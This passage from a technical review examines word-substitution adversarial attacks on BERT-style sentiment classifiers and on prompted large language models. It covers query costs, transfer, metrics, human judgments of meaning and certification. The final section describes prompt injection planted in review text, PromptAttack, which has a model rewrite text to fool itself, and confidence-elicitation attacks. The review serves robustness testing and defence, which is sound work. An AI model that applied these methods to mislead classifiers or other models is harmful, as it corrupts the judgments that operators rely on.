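On BERT and IMDB, this attack flipped 99.70% of the verdicts with an average of 27.49 queries per review. E2A, the earlier attack in the comparison that needed the fewest queries, averaged 39.26. The 27.49 average excludes the queries used in preparation. Enhos and colleagues estimate that building a full dictionary requires scoring about 250,000 pairs of words, which takes under an hour on one data-centre processor. If each pair takes one query, the attack needs about 230 reviews before it saves queries overall compared with TextFooler, which originally needed 1,134 per review. The attack also reached its best average only after 2,000 practice attacks on test reviews, which adjusted the scores. Without this practice, the average was 29.11.

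This result weakens the case for query limits as a defence. A cap of 100 queries per account would have stopped the original TextFooler on most long reviews, but it would hardly hinder an attacker who already has a finished dictionary.

### With gradients, scores or only labels

The attacks described so far need the target's scores but not its weights. (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, describe TextFooler as gradient-based, but it estimates a word's importance by deleting it.)

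An attacker who has the weights can rank words more cheaply. If g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the embedding at a position, replacing word w with word w′ changes the margin by approximately

g · (e(w′) − e(w))

where e(w) is the embedding of w. One forward and one backward pass through the network provide g for every position, so the attacker can estimate the effect of all single replacements without submitting any of them. The estimate is reliable only for small steps, and the distance between two words is often not small. A careful attacker therefore uses gradients to make a shortlist and then runs the classifier on the best candidates.

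A greedy search can't work with labels alone, so *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) starts from a text that is already misclassified. To produce one, the attack selects 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there one by one with random synonyms until the label flips. It then tests restoring each original word separately. Restorations that keep the label flipped are applied in order of how much similarity they regain, and the attack stops before the label would flip back. A genetic search then improves the remaining substitutions.

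The method has to start from a random set of replacements that happens to flip the verdict. It would fail on the three-word review, because 30% of three words is about one word and no single replacement flips the verdict. A long review offers many more combinations, and the attacker can draw again, but each draw uses more queries.

### Trying the altered texts on another model

Jin and colleagues tested how well a transfer attack works on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short word patterns. They collected altered IMDB reviews that fooled one of these models and gave them to the other two.

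| Examples made to fool | Accuracy of BERT | Accuracy of LSTM | Accuracy of CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | – | 85.1% | 84.1% |
| LSTM | 87.9% | – | 74.9% |
| CNN | 90.2% | 84.9% | – |

They call this a moderate degree of transfer, but the transfer to BERT looks weak. BERT misclassified 9.8% of the reviews altered to fool the CNN, compared with about 8% of ordinary IMDB reviews. The proper baseline is probably lower than 8%, since the CNN had classified the original versions of these reviews correctly and they may be easier than average. The experiment also doesn't test transfer between two fine-tuned copies of BERT. An attacker could easily arrange this, and the two models would be far more alike than BERT and the CNN.

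Knowledge of which replacements work seems to transfer between models better than finished adversarial texts do. When Enhos and colleagues built their dictionary on a model similar to the target, they still flipped 97.73% of the predictions, with 31.22 queries on average. A dictionary built on BERT flipped 96.77% on a CNN and 96.40% on a recurrent network. These attackers could query the target and keep trying replacements until one worked, so the rates aren't comparable with the figures in the table. They suggest that a few dozen queries can make up for not knowing the exact model.

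### Four measures

Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the classifier still classifies correctly after the attack. Texts it misclassified before the attack count as errors. This measure is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack might cause more errors.

The success rate is the share of attacked texts whose predicted label flips, and researchers normally attack only texts that the classifier judged correctly. If clean accuracy is A and accuracy under attack is B, the success rate is (A − B)/A. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of 85.0%. A poor classifier can have low accuracy under attack even if the attack flips few of its predictions.

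The share of words changed shows how heavily the attack edited the text. A low share makes it more plausible that a reader would notice nothing, but it proves little, because one badly chosen word can reverse the opinion a text expresses. The number of queries measures how much work the attack took. Enhos and colleagues average it over successful attacks only, which leaves out texts that used up the whole query budget without a change in the predicted label.

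A tester should report all four separately for each direction of error, because results can differ a lot between the two. In a test on news articles, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real article as fake and much harder to make it label a fake one as real.

The sample size limits how much precision is worth reporting. The 95% margin of error is about two percentage points for an accuracy of 10% on 1,000 texts, and about 14 points for an accuracy near 50% on 50 texts.

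### Published results for BERT

All the targets in the following table are BERT models fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The recent measurements come first. An asterisk marks a success rate calculated from the two accuracies, and a dash marks a figure that the source doesn't give for that attack.

| Source | Attack | Dataset | Texts | Accuracy before → under attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
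|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouri and colleagues, 2026 | TextFooler | IMDB | 1,000 | 92.1% → 10.3% | 88.8%* | – | – |
| Bouri and colleagues, 2026 | BERT-Attack | IMDB | 1,000 | 92.1% → 5.8% | 93.7%* | – | – |
| Enhos and colleagues, 2025 | TextFooler | IMDB | 1,000 | – | 99.0% | 14.1% | 107 |
| Enhos and colleagues, 2025 | PWWS | IMDB | 1,000 | – | 97.4% | 7.4% | 1,439 |
| Enhos and colleagues, 2025 | BERT-Attack | IMDB | 1,000 | – | 99.6% | 4.2% | 787 |
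| Enhos and colleagues, 2025 | dictionary attack | IMDB | 1,000 | – | 99.7% | 5.4% | 27 |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | BERT-Attack | IMDB | 1,000 | 90.9% → 11.4% | 87.5%* | 4.4% | 454 |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | BERT-Attack | Yelp | 1,000 | 95.6% → 5.1% | 94.7%* | 4.1% | 273 |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | genetic | IMDB | 50 | – → 45.7% | – | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| Jin and colleagues, 2019 | TextFooler | IMDB | 1,000 | 90.9% → 13.6% | 85.0%* | 6.1% | 1,134 |
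| Jin and colleagues, 2019 | TextFooler | Yelp | 1,000 | 97.0% → 6.6% | 93.2%* | 13.9% | 827 |
| Jin and colleagues, 2019 | TextFooler | MR | 1,000 | 86.0% → 11.5% | 86.6%* | 16.7% | 166 |

An ordinary fine-tuned BERT doesn't withstand these attacks. Even in the least damaging TextFooler result on IMDB, it still correctly classifies fewer than one in six of the reviews it got right before the attack. The rows are otherwise hard to compare, and a difference of a few points between two of them means very little.

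### Why the same attack gives different figures

The table gives three success rates for TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, ranging from 85.0% to 99.0%, with query counts that differ by a factor of ten. Ranking alone takes one query per word, and IMDB reviews average more than 200 words, so the average of 107 queries reported by Enhos and colleagues can't come from the original procedure applied to full-length reviews. They may have used shorter texts, skipped some words or counted queries differently. TextFooler also changed more than twice the share of words in their experiments as in the original ones.

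One likely reason for the higher success rates is that Enhos and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on only 1,000 reviews, while Jin and colleagues used the full IMDB training set of 25,000. A classifier trained on fewer examples may well have smaller margins, though nobody has separated this effect from the others.

The attack's filters also affect the measured damage. Enhos and colleagues set TextFooler's minimum similarity between a word and its replacement at 0.5 instead of the original 0.7, which allows less similar replacements. When Jin and colleagues removed the check on the similarity of the whole text, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB. The original description of this check is ambiguous. According to the text, the check compares a new version with the original review, but in the printed algorithm it compares the new version with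 the one from the previous step, so small changes could add up unnoticed.

The attacks also differ in budget. The genetic attack can change up to 20% of the words, while BERT-Attack, as Enhos and colleagues configured it, can change up to 40%. Cutting reviews to 100 words, as Alzantot and colleagues did, reduces the number of positions to attack and may also leave the classifier with less evidence for its prediction.

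Some differences are probably clerical. In their table, Jin and colleagues give BERT's accuracy on Yelp as 97.0% before the attack and 6.6% under it, but their text gives 95.6% and 6.8%. Li and colleagues report 95.6% and 6.6%, and list 743 queries for the same attack where Jin and colleagues list 827. Anyone who copies a baseline from an earlier paper also copies these discrepancies, along with the earlier filters. To compare two classifiers fairly, a tester has to run the same attack code with the same settings on the same texts.

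### How a weak search makes a fragile model look sound

An attack can fail because no permitted combination flips the verdict or because the search missed one that does. Suppose that in the three-word review, "film" adds −0.1 to the margin and has no replacement, while "gripping" can become "engrossing", which adds 0.3, or "absorbing", which adds 0.5. The second word can become "well-crafted", which adds 0.1 beside "engrossing" but −0.5 beside "absorbing". The greedy search chooses "engrossing" because it lowers the margin further, then substitutes "well-crafted" and ends at 0.3 with the verdict intact. "Absorbing, well-crafted film" has a margin of −0.1, which flips the verdict. A search that had kept both replacements for the first word would have found it with one more query.

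*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the choice of search method matters. It compared three methods on the same target, each with the same five candidate words per position and a limit of changing 25% of the words. The first was TextFooler's greedy search. The second was a particle swarm, which moves a group of altered texts step by step towards the best versions found so far. The third was the paper's own method, PDP, which keeps several of the most promising texts at each step and looks ahead to choose the next position.

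| Search method | Success rate on MR | Success rate on IMDB | Words changed on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's greedy search | 33.8% | 71.4% | 8.5% |
| Particle swarm | 60.7% | 87.1% | 4.3% |
| PDP | 65.0% | 89.9% | 2.9% |

The attacks were run on 956 MR sentences and 1,000 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly. Since BERT's clean accuracy on MR was 89.6%, its accuracy under attack would be about 59% with the greedy search and about 31% with PDP. The classifier and the permitted words are the same in both cases, so the 28-point difference comes entirely from the search.

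This comparison also helps to explain why the genetic attack looks weak in Li and colleagues' results, where BERT kept an accuracy of 45.7% on IMDB. The attack searches more broadly than TextFooler but chooses from at most four words at a time instead of up to 50, so its result doesn't show that searching with a population is a bad idea. In Enhos and colleagues' tests, a particle swarm changed the classifier's prediction on every review it attacked, using an average of 104,624 queries.

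For a small number of replacements, a tester can try every combination. Yang and colleagues did so for 200 texts from each dataset. One replacement was enough to produce an error in 20% of the MR sentences, two in 40%, three in 56.5% and four in 67.5%. The last figure is twice the greedy search's success rate, but the comparison isn't exact because four words can exceed the greedy search's 25% limit in a short sentence. The method soon becomes too slow for long texts. On IMDB, confirming that no combination of up to three replacements produced an error took an average of 6,448 seconds per review, or almost two hours.

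Replacing words at random is the least informative test. For each of 1,000 reviews, Yang and colleagues generated 5,000 texts by choosing randomly from the permitted replacements, again changing up to 25% of the words. For 90.66% of the IMDB reviews, BERT correctly classified more than nine in ten of these texts. PDP had flipped the classification of 89.9% of the reviews it attacked on the same dataset. Evidently, few permitted rewordings of a review are adversarial, but almost every review has at least one. Random replacement therefore gives a fair idea of how BERT copes with ordinary rewording but overstates its resistance to an attacker.

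A tester who reports accuracy under attack should run at least two different searches over the same permitted words, and count a text as correctly classified only if none of them flips the classifier's prediction. If accuracy keeps falling when the query budget doubles, the smaller budget missed some flips and the earlier figure was too high.

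## Fixing the allowed replacements and checking that the meaning survives

A changed prediction counts as an error only if a reader would still give the altered text its original label. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes et al., 2021) includes an IMDB review in which TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive. Anyone who read only that phrase would agree with the new prediction. Whether an attack exposes a weakness in the classifier or just changes the opinion in the review depends on which replacements are allowed, and people have to read the altered texts to find out.

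### Where the candidate words come from

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, which groups synonyms by sense, and pools the synonyms for every sense of a word, whichever sense the sentence uses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) illustrates the problem with a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means expressing a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". But PWWS also offers "urge" and "advocate", which WordNet lists under the sense of pushing for something.

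Chiang and Lee classified 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news items. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense of the word. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. The 75.4% figure probably overstates the problem, because a program assigned the sense of each original word and because WordNet separates senses so finely that synonyms from two neighbouring senses are sometimes interchangeable.

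TextFooler and the genetic attack use counter-fitted word vectors to find candidate replacements. Ordinary word vectors are close together when the words occur in similar contexts, so "good" is near "bad". Counter-fitting adjusts trained vectors by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. BERT-Attack takes its candidates from BERT's predictions, which can include antonyms.

Chiang and Lee compared the top 30 candidates from each source with WordNet. The table gives the average number of words of each type.

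| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

(Chiang and Lee say that BERT-Attack masks the word, whereas Li and colleagues, who designed it, say they leave it visible.)

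Counter-fitting does remove antonyms. The last column looks bad partly because few English words have close to 30 synonyms, so a list that long must consist mostly of other words. Chiang and Lee also did not have people judge those words. A shorter list would contain fewer unsuitable words, but it would also make attacks less successful, so researchers who want high success rates have little reason to use one.

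### What the filters miss

Attacks use filters to remove bad candidates. The simplest filter requires a minimum similarity between the vectors of the old and new words. Chiang and Lee measured how well similarity in the counter-fitted space separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Similarity scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. It scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, so raising the threshold favours "films" over "movie" as a replacement for "film".

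A second filter compares whole passages, usually with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in each news item and found that antonyms lowered the similarity score about as little as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were randomly chosen common words, the score stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The encoder produces similar vectors for passages that share most of their words, even if the remaining words reverse the meaning.

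Some attacks also run LanguageTool, a free grammar checker. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item.

A fluency filter uses a language model to reject replacements that make a passage much less probable. It removes some nonsense but doesn't detect changes in meaning. Jia and colleagues used such a filter, and their published examples include "worst" becoming "toughest" and "bad" becoming "wicked". In a positive review, "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie" became "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie".

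### What readers think of the altered texts

Whether the meaning survives depends heavily on what researchers ask. To test TextFooler, Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge whether altered sentences were similar to the originals, dissimilar or ambiguous, using 100 sentences per task. The film-review sentences in this check were made to fool an LSTM, not BERT.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, object that people may call two texts similar just because they differ in only a few words. They instead asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable score. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In a separate test, judges correctly classified film-review sentences as real or computer-altered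 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had crowd workers judge individual replacements, 100 from each of four attacks on BERT that had targeted news items and Yelp reviews. The workers saw a short fragment before and after the change, with the changed word highlighted, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the meaning had survived. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24% of TextFooler's replacements, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of those from BAE, another attack that gets its candidates from BERT.

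Most altered texts contain several replacements, so Hauser and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each one is acceptable. If 24% of replacements are acceptable, there is a 5.8% chance that both replacements in a text with two are acceptable, and a 1.4% chance that all three are in a text with three. They applied this calculation to the number of words each attack changed and got their main result, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the meaning.

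Hauser and colleagues did not have anyone rate whole texts to confirm this figure, and their calculation assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. If acceptable replacements tend to occur together, because some reviews use words with many close synonyms, more texts are valid than the formula predicts. They argue, plausibly but without testing it, that the true share is probably even lower than their estimate, since people become less willing to accept a text as the changes add up.

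Mozes and colleagues tested whether people could do better than the programs. They gave 43 crowd workers a total of 170 IMDB reviews and asked them to replace single words, preserving meaning and grammar, until RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reversed its classification. The workers saw the model's new classification and confidence after each attempt. They succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, but a separate group of readers found that only 58% of those still had their original sentiment. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4%, and 93% of those kept their sentiment. Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, which probably makes the 58% and 93% figures somewhat too high.

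The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 adults about nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using film and Yelp reviews of at most 50 words. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The paper presents the remaining 28.14% of altered texts as ones people would classify differently, but participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals. If participants misread altered texts at the same rate, the attacks changed the sentiment in about 22% of cases.

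| Attack | Single replacements that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Short texts with correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | IMDB reviews that keep the sentiment (Mozes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic, faster version | – | 84.2% | 86% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | – |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | – |
| Particle swarm | – | 63.5% | 82% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 82% |
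| Human workers | – | – | 58% |

### Changed meaning, unchanged label

The claim that most successful attacks change the meaning is well supported for the words TextFooler alters, but wrong for the sentiment of the whole text. Only a quarter of its replacements satisfied readers, yet roughly nine in ten of its altered reviews still had the right label. For example, readers gave the review with the "neatest" movie an average of 1.0 on a five-point scale, the most negative rating possible, because the rest of the text left no doubt about the reviewer's opinion.

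A short text has fewer other words to make up for a bad replacement. This may be why BAE's texts kept their sentiment far more often in the IMDB study than in the short-text study, although the two studies also attacked different models. Participants labelled BAE's short texts correctly only slightly more often than chance, so its successes on them are weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that changing a larger share of the words lowered people's ratings of how well the meaning survived, but had no significant effect on whether they chose the right label. Multiplying the probabilities for single replacements, as Hauser and colleagues did, may therefore be reasonable for meaning but would be misleading for sentiment.

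Which standard matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants customers to understand a damning review while the software classifies it as positive only needs to preserve the sentiment. A company that must defend every phrase of its annual report must meet the stricter standard. None of the nine attacks would suit an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, since participants judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals.

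The odd word choices also help to explain why the attacks succeed. In the Yelp training data, the words that TextFooler inserted occurred a median of 19 times, against 4,240 for the words it replaced. More than half of the inserted words were relatively more common in reviews of the opposite class. Even a classifier that just adds up word scores would be vulnerable.

### What remains under strict filters

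Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for passages, and added a grammar check using LanguageTool. They then ran the original and the strict version against BERT, and removed one filter at a time from the strict version.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original → strict | 3.41 → 4.06 | 3.05 → 3.94 | 3.37 → 4.18 |
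| Success rate, original | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, strict | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Strict without word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Strict without passage similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Strict without grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 91%, an attack with a 13.9% success rate lowers its accuracy to about 78%. With the original filters, its accuracy under attack would be about 14%. The threshold on word similarity accounts for most of the difference. A weak search is unlikely to explain the low success rates, because a genetic search under the same strict filters flipped only 12.0% of the MR verdicts.

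Some of the remaining successful attacks change a word's form. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", replacing "film" with "films" flipped BERT's prediction. The new sentence is a little odd, but it expresses the same opinion, so this is a real error by the classifier.

The strict thresholds also exclude good replacements. Because their workers accepted many replacements that scored below 0.9, Hauser and colleagues tested milder settings. They also made TextFooler compare each new version with the original text instead of the previous version. On Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, this correction alone reduced the success rate from 90.47% to 49.22%. With minimums of 0.7 for words and 0.9 for passages, the rate was 25.18%, and with 0.8 and 0.9 it was 11.09%.

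These attacks can therefore flip the predicted sentiment of roughly 5% to 25% of reviews without much change in meaning, depending on how strictly one defines a synonym. BERT is far less fragile than the usual success rates suggest. But if an attacker can draft 20 reviews and post the one that works, the title of Hauser and colleagues' paper goes too far in calling BERT robust.

### Why a proof needs fixed sets

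Proving that no permitted text changes the classifier's prediction requires an exact definition of the permitted texts. The original genetic attack doesn't have one that is easy to use. It makes one replacement at a time and looks for the next among the neighbours of the current words, so it can replace the same word repeatedly. In an invented example, "dull" might become "quiet", then "calm", then "serene". Each step is defensible, but "serene" doesn't mean the same as "dull". The attack's fluency filter also scores each replacement in the current version of the text, so a change in one place can permit or forbid a change in another, and the permitted texts depend on the order of the edits.

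Jia and colleagues removed this dependence by defining the substitution sets from the original text. For each word, they take up to eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space, within a maximum distance. A neighbour w′ enters the set S(x,i) if

log P(passage with w′ at position i) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5

The passage is the word and up to six words on either side, all in their original form, and P is the probability a language model assigns to it. If the logarithm is natural, a replacement may make the passage up to about 150 times less probable. Each word can change only once. The fluency filter applies only in testing. Training uses all the neighbours so that the model doesn't adapt to one particular filter.

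As a result, the replacements allowed at one position no longer depend on those made at the others. A verification method can calculate the range of possible embeddings at each position separately, and together the ranges cover every combination of replacements. The shortcut for the additive classifier in the first section, which picked the worst word at each position, also relies on this independence.

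The drawback is that the filter tests each replacement beside the original words, not the other replacements. In one example, two changes that had each passed the filter separately turned "I ca n't wait till this comes out on DVD" into "I could n't wait unless this comes out on DVD".

Fixed sets also raise a problem when the classifier is in use, because its operator receives the altered text and doesn't know the original. A certificate for the received text guarantees the same verdict for the original only if the original is in the received text's perturbation space. Nearest-neighbour sets don't ensure this, because "toughest" can be among the eight words closest to "worst" even if eight other words are closer to "toughest" than "worst" is.

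### How many texts the sets allow

A word with all eight replacements multiplies the number of permitted texts by nine. About 32 such words produce the median of 10³¹ texts for IMDB reviews, and about 284 produce the maximum of 10²⁷¹. These reviews average more than 200 words, so the median would be far higher if every word had eight replacements, but many words have few or none.

Giving all neighbouring words the same embedding would make a proof unnecessary, but as the first section explained, chains of neighbours would then put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group, including "good" and "bad". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, so merging would not affect them. Only the other 6,489 words, or 13% of the vocabulary, belonged to smaller groups where merging might be useful. Splitting the large group would preserve some distinctions between words, but it would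 also separate some neighbours, and swapping those neighbours could again change the classifier's prediction.

### What readers make of the fixed sets

Jia and colleagues justify their sets of allowed replacements with a human evaluation by Alzantot and colleagues, in which people found the genetic attack's texts similar to the originals and gave them the same labels. Morris and colleagues measured an average of 2.70 out of 5, which casts doubt on this, but their score applies to the original attack, which could replace a word repeatedly.

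Better evidence comes from the faster version of the genetic attack, which Mozes and colleagues say incorporates the changes by Jia and colleagues. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, its texts scored highest of the nine attacks for preserving meaning, but only 2.67 out of 4. Participants labelled 84.2% of them correctly, not significantly different from the 88.78% for unaltered texts.

This attack changes at most 20% of the words, whereas a certificate for the fixed sets also covers texts in which every replaceable word has changed. None of these studies tested human readers on texts altered that heavily. Some of those texts surely express a different opinion from the original, and the classifier would have to mislabel them to be certified.

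Fixed sets at least let people inspect the replacements before anyone trains, attacks or certifies a model. An operator who thinks "the toughest film of the year" could be praise can remove "toughest" from the set for "worst". The certificate is then easier to obtain, but it no longer covers an attacker who makes that substitution.

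## Testing a large language model prompted to judge sentiment

Many systems now judge sentiment with a general-purpose large language model instead of a classifier fine-tuned on reviews. They send the model each review with an instruction, or prompt, such as "Is this review positive or negative? Answer in one word", and a program reads the label from the reply. The prompt may include a few labelled examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting).

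The substitution sets from the previous section work just as well here. But the test is harder to run, and the verdict can depend on the instruction as well as the text being judged.

### Hidden scores, varying replies, cost and versions

Providers of commercial models often return only the generated text. Without scores, an ordinary greedy search doesn't work.

The reply can also differ between runs, because language models usually pick each token at random from the most probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model gives an unaltered review the wrong label in 5% of runs. A tester who submits 40 rewordings that don't affect this error rate, and stops at the first wrong label, has an 87% chance of recording a successful attack (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Setting the temperature to zero reduces this problem. The tester should also run both the original and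 the altered text several times, and count a flip only if most runs agree. However, if the operator labels each review in a single run, an attack can succeed through random variation alone, so the single-run error rate is also worth reporting.

Every query costs money. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per query, and with the query counts that Enhos and colleagues measured on BERT, attacking 1,000 reviews would cost about $27 with their dictionary attack, $787 with BERT-Attack and over $100,000 with the particle swarm. Using another language model to rewrite the texts can be affordable. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) spent between $0.015 and $0.070 per text when attacking GPT-4o this way.

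Finally, the provider may change the model without changing its name. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), a comparison of models on financial news, gives dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, so readers know which models it tested. Testers should also record the dated version, keep the altered texts and run them again whenever the version changes.

### Altering the instruction

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied TextFooler, BERT-Attack and five other methods to the instruction and left the 872 SST-2 sentences unchanged. One altered instruction can affect how the model judges every sentence. The table gives the share of its accuracy that each model lost, averaged over the altered instructions.

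| Model | Accuracy lost on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 3% |
| Flan-T5-large | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 83% |

Vicuna's loss is too large to come from misjudged sentiment alone. Whatever its accuracy was before, it ended below 17%, while guessing between two labels would give about 50%. Presumably the model often stopped producing a usable label. GPT-4's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 points, so some altered instructions probably did little harm and others a lot. Zhu and colleagues considered a direct attack on GPT-4 too expensive and reused instructions made to fool ChatGPT, so a direct attack might have done more damage.

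Adding three labelled examples helped somewhat, reducing the average loss on SST-2 from 28–31% to 22–24% across the models.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that the wording of the instruction had no significant influence on robustness. This is compatible with the *PromptRobust* result, because *DecodingTrust* compared several instructions designed for the task, whereas *PromptRobust* searched for alterations that did damage. An operator who writes a sensible instruction and tries a few paraphrases is in the situation that *DecodingTrust* tested.

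Reviewers can't edit the operator's instruction, so the model's sensitivity to its wording is mainly a reliability problem. To measure the effect of word substitution, a tester should keep the instruction fixed, then repeat the whole test with two or three paraphrases of it. If the instruction and the review both change at once, the tester can't tell which caused a flip.

A reviewer can put their own instruction into the text of a review, which is called prompt injection. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) measured zero-shot sentiment accuracy before and after adding such an instruction as a suffix. GPT-5 fell from 93.0% to 47.5%, GPT-4o from 90.5% to 85.0% and mistral-large from 90.5% to 82.0%. These figures don't measure the effect of synonyms, but they show that a newer model isn't necessarily harder to mislead than its predecessor. A test limited to word substitution would miss prompt injection,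 which most attackers would find easier than searching for synonyms.

### Altering the review: the tests of 2021 to 2023

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, the best-known collection of altered texts, built by applying 14 attack methods to tasks from GLUE. Its sentiment part has 1,420 test texts based on SST-2. Only 470 of them, about a third, come from attacks that purely substitute words (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and a particle swarm attack). The rest contain typos, paraphrases or distracting additions, combine several word-level methods, or come from hand-written templates. A single AdvGLUE score therefore can't be used as a measure of resistance to synonyms.

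The human check was unusually thorough. Five people judged each text generated by a word-level or paraphrasing attack, and the text was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label. The researchers exempted the distracting additions and the template sentences because they already considered them valid.

The detailed figures in *Adversarial GLUE* imply that a clear change of label affected only 4% to 12% of the texts the attacks produced, although the abstract attributes the loss of about 90% of them to changed meanings and misled annotators. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts because they failed to fool all three of the models used to make them, or because the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. People disagreed about 30% to 40% of the remaining texts and gave another 20% to 30% a different label. Some of the texts that the filters removed may also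 have had a clear change of label.

AdvGLUE's texts were made to fool BERT and its relative RoBERTa, so using them on a large language model is a transfer attack. *DecodingTrust* reports that GPT-4 classified 78.2% of them correctly and GPT-3.5 67.4%, averaged over all tasks, not just sentiment. Accuracy was much lower on AdvGLUE++, a newer set made by attacking open language models, where GPT-4 classified 55.6% of the texts made to fool Alpaca-7B correctly and GPT-3.5 49.2%. Texts written against a closer relative of the target evidently cause more errors, and the older set overstates how robust language models are.

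Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, attacked GPT-3.5 directly. Their method, PromptAttack, gives the model a sentence with its correct label and asks it to rewrite the sentence so that the meaning stays the same but the model would misclassify it. On SST-2, the attack succeeded on 75.2% of the texts, compared with 33.0% for the ready-made adversarial texts in AdvGLUE.

The 75.2% covers more than word substitution, because PromptAttack combines nine kinds of change, from typos to paraphrases to a meaningless username at the end, and counts a success if any version works. Some successes are true synonym swaps. In one published example, replacing "just" with "simply" in "this just felt like it did" changed GPT-3.5's verdict from negative to positive. Xu and colleagues checked whether the meaning was preserved by using an automatic similarity score and a limit on the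 share of words changed.

PromptAttack rarely succeeded against newer models when Sultana and colleagues tested it in 2025. They ran it without its filters on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and it succeeded on at most 1.15% of the texts in any of five datasets. Those datasets cover spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 75.2%. It also doesn't prove that GPT-4o is robust, because Sultana and colleagues' own attacks, which rewrite the text freely, succeeded on 25% to 97% of the texts, depending on the dataset.

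### A direct test with synonyms in 2025

The clearest measurement for a prompted model is in Formento, Foo and Ng's *Confidence Elicitation* (2025). They attacked two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on SST-2, changing only words in the review sentence. The attacker can't see the model's scores, so they ask the model how confident it is.

The attack first prompts the model for 20 guesses at the label and then for its confidence in each, on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". It converts these words into points from 1 to 5, adds up the points for each label and treats a label's share of the total as its probability. It then runs a greedy search over up to five randomly chosen words, trying synonyms from the counter-fitted word vectors and keeping a replacement if it lowers the correct label's share.

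Formento and colleagues compared their attack with two that use only the label, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, and with the word-replacement part of PromptAttack.

| Attack | Accuracy of Llama-3-8B | Accuracy of Mistral-7B | Queries per success on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 87.9% | – |
| PromptAttack, words only | 88.4% | 84.7% | – |
| TextHoaxer | 82.9% | 74.3% | 171 |
| SSPAttack | 81.9% | 75.3% | 83 |
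| Asking for confidence | 72.7% | 71.8% | 26 |

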